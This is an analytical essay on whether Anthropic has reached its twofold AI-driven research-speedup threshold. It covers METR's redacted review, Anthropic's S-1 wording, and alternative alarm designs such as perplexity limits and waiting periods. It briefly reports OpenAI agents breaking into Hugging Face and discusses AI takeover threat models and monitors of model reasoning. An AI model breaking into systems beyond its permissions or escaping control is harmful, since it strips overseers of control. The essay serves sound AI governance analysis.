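Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own speedup. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, a 12-fold labour speedup would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people put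 little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

Cotra works backwards from a doubled overall pace to the labour speedup behind it, much as Greenblatt did. She assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, and gets a labour speedup of 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out. Before AI helped much, new staff and new chips arrived quickly enough to make up for this. To hold a higher pace, labour has to grow faster than it used to. The number of people can't grow that fast, so the speedup from AI must keep rising. Cotra estimates that after several months at the higher pace, the necessary speedup would be around 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

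Cotra's argument may explain why the speedup that Anthropic's staff reported tripled between March and October, from 4 to 12, even though the slope of the index stayed about the same. If she is right, the additional help went into maintaining the pace as the work got harder. Alternatively, the Slack polls may have reflected enthusiasm more than output. Her figure of 10 and the staff's figure of 12 do not really confirm each other, because she derived hers by assuming that AI doubled the pace.

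thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR now sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, because it found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent this in the coming year. It isn't confident about that, because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

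### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, from which the company could remove anything not already public. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, forecasts for future models and details of the possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

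Readers can therefore examine the trend in the index, which shows the acceleration but not its cause, and have to take METR's word for the rest. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have ended the argument. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that METR worries about. He also said that many of METR's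 conclusions matched his own.

His argument is good for descriptions of methods but weaker for totals, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, since a competitor learns little from a growth rate about how to achieve it. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth having even with them. He supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to obtain the full report. That would let somebody outside the company check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

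METR's independence also has limits, most of which it disclosed itself. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing a company's redactions. That gives it a reason to be gentle, though it put its criticism of the redactions at the top of this report.

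### Whether a pace of 2 meets the threshold

The April version of Anthropic's policy compares the company's pace with the pace it would expect today without significant AI help. METR's figures use the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 as the baseline, so they have to be converted. If that baseline is 1, a pace of 2.0 is an increase of 1.0. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes account for 0.2, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times (2.0 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, which is below the threshold.

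The table gives the same ratio across METR's range, for different shares of the increase due to AI.

| Current pace (March 2024 to October 2025 = 1) | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

With AI's share at 80%, the ratio would reach 2 at a pace of about 2.7, which is just inside the index's confidence interval.

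The calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing during the baseline period, which isn't quite true. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff already reported being 50% more productive with Claude, which implies that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast. That would mean AI supplied about a sixth of the progress near the end of the period, and presumably very little at the start. If AI's share averaged 8%, the pace without AI was 0.92 times the actual baseline pace then and would be 1.12 times that pace now, and the ratio rises to 1.8. For the ratio to reach 2, AI would need to have supplied a fifth of all progress throughout the baseline period.

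By then, the April wording was out of date. Cotra describes a version of the policy, in effect since July 2026, which compares progress with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as that, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause. The baseline is again a historical period, as it was in February. The 0.2 from other causes no longer has to be subtracted, because AI only needs to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

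She may well be right under the July wording, but METR's central estimate is so close to the threshold that small changes in the baseline could change the answer. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company had once sustained 18 points a year instead of 15, its current 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. Removing the effect of AI help during the baseline period, 8% in the earlier example, would instead raise the index's ratio from 1.9 to about 2.1.

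The policy is also about capabilities overall, whereas METR's estimate covers only *well-specified tasks*, those that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. Suppose Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as the baseline on well-specified tasks but only 1.3 times as fast on everything else. If both kinds of task count equally, the overall pace is 1.65 times the baseline. Nobody has a comparable index for messy work, so this part of the test depends on judgement whichever baseline applies.

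### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic made its own statement about the threshold in a document for investors three days before METR's report. On October 26, it had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the first public amendment to November 2, and Rijo noticed that the amendment added text about AI safety. On November 6, Cotra quoted a statement from that week's filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

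Companies tend to mention every serious risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the word "may" is not a forecast. Still, the statement differs greatly from what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's Risk Report that month said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

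METR reviewed that report separately and also read a private version. Brinsa, a consultant, writes that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic also said it was plausible that its overall acceleration had exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

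The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold. That mattered more than usual because the policy doesn't require certainty. Anthropic could have told readers "about 2, probably slightly less" without revealing any research methods.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share-offering documents again on November 10, setting a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The company does not appear to have declared the threshold met since METR's report.

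Anthropic might not need any new measurement to meet its own definition, because expecting the doubling is enough. The definition is already met if the company's leaders think it more likely than not that Anthropic will soon be improving its models at twice the old rate, with AI as a plausible cause. The phrase "may imminently meet" is consistent with that belief, but also with thinking that the chance is one in five.

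## Whether a point on a rising curve can serve as a precommitted alarm

In November 2026, Cotra thought that Anthropic had crossed its twofold line, while the company said only that it might soon. A sceptic would expect this sort of muddle at any alarm point on a gradual curve, for these reasons:

1. An alarm gets people to act only if everyone recognises the event that sets it off.
2. A gradual rise contains no such event.
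3. Somebody therefore has to pick a number, and any number is arbitrary.
4. As the curve nears an arbitrary number, people who would lose by acting will dispute the reading or move the number.

If all of this is true, a company that promises to act at a speedup of 2 has promised very little.

### The fire alarm argument

The idea that an alarm needs a recognisable event comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He starts with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who sat alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

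Yudkowsky argues that people stay put because they see calm faces around them and decide the smoke can't be serious. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms turn out to be drills or mistakes. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expected no such alarm for AI, only signs that some experts would find frightening and others would explain away, more or less until the end.

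The autumn of 2026 fits this fairly well. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) recalls that the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours, Nvidia's head dissented, and Washington then called it a hoax. So even a break-in that newspapers could date left room for argument. Anthropic's own threshold of a twofold speedup played no visible part, because the company had said in August that it had not yet reached that threshold.

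The idea that a gradual rise contains no such event is the ancient paradox of the heap, usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. Similarly, if a speedup of some size calls for no response, neither does one that is 1% larger, and seventy such steps lead from no speedup to a doubling. Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Timothy Williamson thinks that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Supervaluationists think that there are many equally good places to draw it. On both views, studying the curve more closely won't reveal where to stop. (The critical feedback strength, above which gains compound, would be a less arbitrary place, but nobody can yet tell when a lab passes it.)

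In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes electric current through his body and has a thousand settings above zero. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so, deciding one step at a time, he takes the money every week and ends up in such pain that he would gladly return all of it. Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keeping to it, even though one more turn will look harmless when the time comes. This is a good argument for having an arbitrary line, and it also explains why a company just below its line, at a speedup of 1.99, will be tempted to carry on.

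Governments have changed limits they set in advance. The countries that share the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. When France and Germany exceeded that limit, European finance ministers declined in November 2003 to take the next step against them, and in 2005 they loosened the rules. Anthropic's threshold had three different baselines between February and July 2026. The July wording made the threshold easier to meet than the April wording had, so the company was not clearly escaping its own rule. But anyone who planned in the spring to measure Anthropic's pace would have needed a different baseline by the summer.

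### Arbitrary lines that work

An arbitrary line can still be useful. Drivers, police and courts all use a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, even though no fact about roads makes 30 safe and 31 dangerous. Drivers can disagree with the choice of 30 and still know what the limit is. Police in England generally start penalising drivers in a 30 zone at 35, partly to allow for measurement error.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, explains how people converge on such lines. Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These are *focal points*, choices people make because they expect others to make them too. A doubling is a decent focal point for research speed. Someone who thinks the danger starts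 at a 1.7x speedup and someone who thinks it starts at 2.4x can both see why others would settle on 2x.

The sceptic can also cite Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which observes that "no gas" is a much easier limit for armies to keep than "some gas", which raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. For AI research, the equivalent limit would be no AI help at all, which every frontier company passed years ago. The next difference in kind is research with no people, and by then it may be too late to respond, so any line drawn between the two has to be a matter of degree.

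Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives a reason to agree on such a line early. An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI can do X, its developer must have protections Y in place", and the developer must delay the AI if the protections aren't ready. People who expect the capability next year and people who expect it in thirty years can both sign, because the doubters expect the promise to require nothing of them for a long time. Signing gets harder as the capability approaches and the companies can see who would have to stop.

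Britain's inflation target may be the closest working model for a speedup line. It also applies to a rate of change, and no theory singles out 2% as the right one. The Bank of England has to meet the target but can't change it, because the government sets it. The Office for National Statistics, not the Bank, calculates inflation. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter explaining why.

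### What a speedup line would need

An arbitrary threshold can work as a precommitted alarm only if it has a fixed measure and baseline, an outside judge, a rule for uncertain readings, and a response chosen in advance. These also have to be hard to change once the threshold is near. The twofold speedup threshold is weak on most of these requirements.

The measure is hard to define because "twice the pace" assumes a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts of progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that AI has no such scale. If a student's chance of beating you on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it doesn't follow that the student gained the same amount of ability each time. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in IQ, modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores.

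Whether progress has sped up can depend on the scale used to score models. Suppose three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40. The yearly gain has doubled from 10 points to 20. On a logarithmic scale, which ranks the models in the same order, the two gains are equal and progress has not sped up. A limit on the score itself avoids this problem, because the third model is above a limit of 30 on either scale.

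Whoever sets a speedup line can at best commit to one index, including its benchmarks and method. That at least prevents anyone from choosing a scale after seeing the results. But models keep becoming too capable for the benchmarks to measure, as happened with Mythos Preview, so somebody would need the authority to replace the benchmarks.

Anthropic still decides for itself whether a model is past the threshold. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check its reasoning, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that evaluators have not received that full access, because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. Even with full access, evaluators would only be auditing the decision unless they also had the power to make it.

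The required response is only partly fixed, because crossing the line obliges Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations. The company can also amend its own policy. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the company's newest voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei now wants a law, which would be harder to amend.

### What a late reading costs

Suppose the part of a company's speedup due to AI, which is the speedup minus one, doubles every six months. The speedup is 2 today, so it will be 3 in six months and 5 in a year. If the company needs nine months to confirm that it has reached 2, the true speedup by then will be 1 + 2^1.5, or about 3.8.

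The company has also made more than two years' worth of ordinary progress since the line was crossed. At a speedup of 3, one month of work brings as much progress as three months did at the baseline pace, and the nine months add up to about 25 baseline months.

| Months needed to confirm | True speedup by then | Baseline months of progress since the crossing | Line that would give confirmation at 2x |
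|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 25 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 38 | 1.25 |

The six-month doubling time is an assumption, though Kokotajlo's median forecast has coding uplift doubling slightly faster. If doubling took a year, the speedup would still reach 2.7 by the end of a nine-month delay, after progress that would have taken 21 months at the baseline pace.

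Nine months is a reasonable time to wait for a trend to become clear, but even a quicker judgement can come months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low. Even with extensive access to the company's private data, METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date. On the illustrative curve, a speedup of 2 in mid-July would have been about 2.5 by then.

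A company that needs nine months to act would have to set its line at about 1.35 if it wants to act when the true speedup is 2. A line that low is prone to false alarms because the measurements are noisy. METR's best guess for Anthropic's speedup is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Suppose that nine readings in ten fall within that factor of the truth. A company whose AI gives it no speedup would then get a reading above 1.35 about one time in eight. If it took four independent readings a year, it would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that year. With a line at 2, the chance of a false alarm would be only about 0.3% per reading.

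Anthropic's policy avoids the wait in principle, because expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But a company's expectation is even harder for an outsider to check than its speedup.

### When the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3

ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as writing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it’s hard to say exactly how much". With a range as wide as METR's, a threshold of 2 means little until someone specifies how sure the company must be that it has been crossed. The table compares four rules using the same curve. It assumes that a range like METR's covers 90% of the possibilities, though METR doesn't attach a probability to its range. The table leaves out the time needed to take the measurement.

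| The company acts when | Best guess at that moment | Timing relative to the true crossing | Would a range of 1.3 to 3 set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top of the range reaches 2 | 1.3 | 10 months early | Yes |
| The chance of being past 2 reaches 20% | 1.6 | 4 months early | Yes |
| The best guess reaches 2 | 2.0 | On time, on average | Just about |
| The bottom of the range reaches 2 | 3.0 | 6 months late | No |

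Acting on the best guess treats a needless delay and a missed crossing as equally bad. A missed crossing is probably worse, since a company can resume work after a delay but can't undo what happens after a missed crossing. If a missed crossing is four times as bad, the company should act once the chance of a crossing reaches one in five. In general, if it is *n* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1).

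If *n* is 99, the company should act at a 1% chance, which with errors of this size means a best guess of only 1.1. An alarm set at 1.1 would be on nearly all the time, so anyone who thinks *n* is that large should ask for a permanent limit on AI research instead of worrying about where to set the alarm.

The choice of rule also changes a company's incentives. A company that has to act only when the bottom of the range reaches 2 benefits from vague measurements and heavy redactions, because they widen the range and lower the bottom. If it has to act when the top reaches 2, it benefits from measuring carefully and showing its evidence, but whoever reports the range could then trigger the alarm by overstating their uncertainty.

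The best of these rules seems to be a stated probability threshold well below one half, with an outside judge estimating the probability. The threshold makes explicit how the company weighs a false alarm against a missed one, and it would have made clear in November whether the company had to act. Anthropic's policy sets no probability, so the phrase "may imminently meet" left the company's obligations unclear.

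### Lines that come earlier, or measure something else

A single alarm point has to be early enough to leave time to respond and late enough to justify a drastic response. With several alarm points, no single one has to do both. On the illustrative curve, a company would pass speedups of 1.25, 1.5 and 2 at six-month intervals. It might publish its estimate at 1.25, bring in an outside team at 1.5 and hold back new models at 2. A false alarm at 1.25 would then lead only to an unnecessary report. The danger is that people get used to crossings after which little happens, and stop taking the crossing at 2 seriously.

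A ladder can also be based on capabilities. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. These checkpoints would test whether a given model is safe enough rather than how much AI has sped up research. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think this is the wrong way to slow AI development at present, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

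| Design | What somebody has to measure | Needs a speedup estimate? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speedup line | Current pace and baseline pace | Yes | Confirmation comes late |
| Ladder of speedup lines | The same | Yes | Early crossings may lose their meaning |
| Limit on task length | The longest tasks that AI completes half the time | No | Tests need very long tasks |
| Perplexity limit | How well a model predicts a fixed text | No | Misses gains made after pretraining |
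| Waiting period | Whether a new model is significantly more capable | No | A short wait changes little |
| Cap on research computing power | Computing power used for research | No | Better methods get more from the same chips |

The critic of OpenAI's policy proposed the limit on task length, which is to halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. They thought it left the world roughly two years to prepare, given a doubling time of about three and a half months.

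The time horizon rises so steeply that measurement errors matter less than they do for the speedup, an advantage the critic doesn't mention. If a time horizon reading is twice the true value, the alarm goes off one doubling, or three and a half months, early. On the illustrative curve, a speedup reading only one and a half times the true value triggers an alarm set at 2 about ten months early.

Building the test would be slow, though. If a person has to do each task once to show how long it takes, fifty two-month tasks would need more than eight years of skilled work. Research can also speed up a great deal before the limit applies. In METR's example, people at the lab only choose the direction. If AI did the rest in pieces of a day or two, the lab might nearly double its pace while the AI's time horizon was still far below two months.

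### The perplexity proposal

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. AI companies already track it closely. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

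Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a score of 0.69 means that the geometric average of those probabilities was about 50%.

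The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which abilities appeared in OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, equivalent to a probability of 37%. GPT-4, which could use step-by-step reasoning productively, scored about 0.91 (40%). A model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics scored about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Exame (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation rather than a proposed ceiling, and that the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code.

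He proposes that developers agree not to go past a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A suitable milestone might be a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing a Reuters report, notes that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The proposal also doesn't give a number for the limit.

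A perplexity limit can be applied without working out how much of the progress is due to AI. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as saying that perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which it attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. A perplexity limit would count all of that acceleration, while a threshold that counts only the speedup due to AI would exclude most of it.

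A perplexity limit might also avoid the delay. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accurately predicted the model's final score on OpenAI's internal code from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If such predictions still work, a company could know before starting a large run whether the model would cross the limit.

The most serious objection is that perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length, and they became far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem, which is one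 reason he wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

Companies also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. To allow a comparison, Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and the same tokens, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte, a similar measure that doesn't depend on how the text is split. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts it but grants that it is possible.

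*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves mathematically that a model with lower log-perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose two models each choose between two answers. One always gives the right answer a probability of 55%, so its first choice is always correct and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The other gives the right answer 99% in nine cases out of ten and 20% in the tenth, so it is wrong a tenth of the time, but its log-perplexity is only 0.17. This probably matters little for differences as large as that between GPT-3.5 and a model at 0.76, but it matters more if a company is arguing about whether it is just above or just below a limit.

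Nobody knows where the limit should be, either. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A perplexity limit would therefore be as arbitrary as a twofold speedup. But companies could agree much more easily on whether a model had crossed it, as long as they used the same test.

### A waiting period before a new model works on its successor

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He argues that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities, and he wants a principled way to draw a line within that range. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' abilities. A government agency could extend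 the period.

Anthropic will begin by waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. According to Parekh, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay.

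A waiting period doesn't require a baseline, attribution or an estimate of the speedup. It also becomes stricter as self-improvement gets faster. If a company takes 90 days to go from one model to the next, a 14-day wait makes each cycle about 16% longer. If AI help cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer, and a 10-day cycle would more than double. With a 90-day wait, there could be at most about four rounds of improvement a year, however good the models became. The wait limits how short each round can get, and shrinking rounds are the most dangerous feature of the runaway curves.

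Somebody still has to decide which models count as significantly more capable. A company could release many small improvements and argue that none of them qualifies. The previous model also remains available during the wait, so research continues at nearly the old speed.

Lifland has estimated how much time the waits would gain, using the AI Futures Model and generously assuming that every small improvement has to wait, starting in January 2027. His median results are:

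| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The one-off six-week pretraining delay has a much weaker effect in the model, because the rest of the company's research continues. It postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. He says the results for the waiting periods are also highly uncertain, but he thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice.

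The mathematician Olle Häggström is far less impressed by the promise. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring the company to the point where it could no longer stop its AI from taking control. Waiting 14 days for each generation would delay that point by only 84 days. He had earlier compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure for the proposed speed.

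If anything, Häggström's calculation overstates the delay from the 14-day wait, because it assumes that no progress happens while the new model is idle. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. That is much more than in Lifland's model, mainly because his model lets the company keep working with its older AI. Amodei could fairly reply that he called the 14 days a first small step and recommended a much longer wait for everyone. Häggström answers that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

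Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether to stop altogether. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. He thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, much longer than the United States' lead over China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

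A waiting period is a poor substitute for the pause these critics want, since it delays things by months at most and doesn't depend on whether the new model is dangerous. But Anthropic's 14-day wait takes effect without anyone having to agree on how fast the company is progressing.
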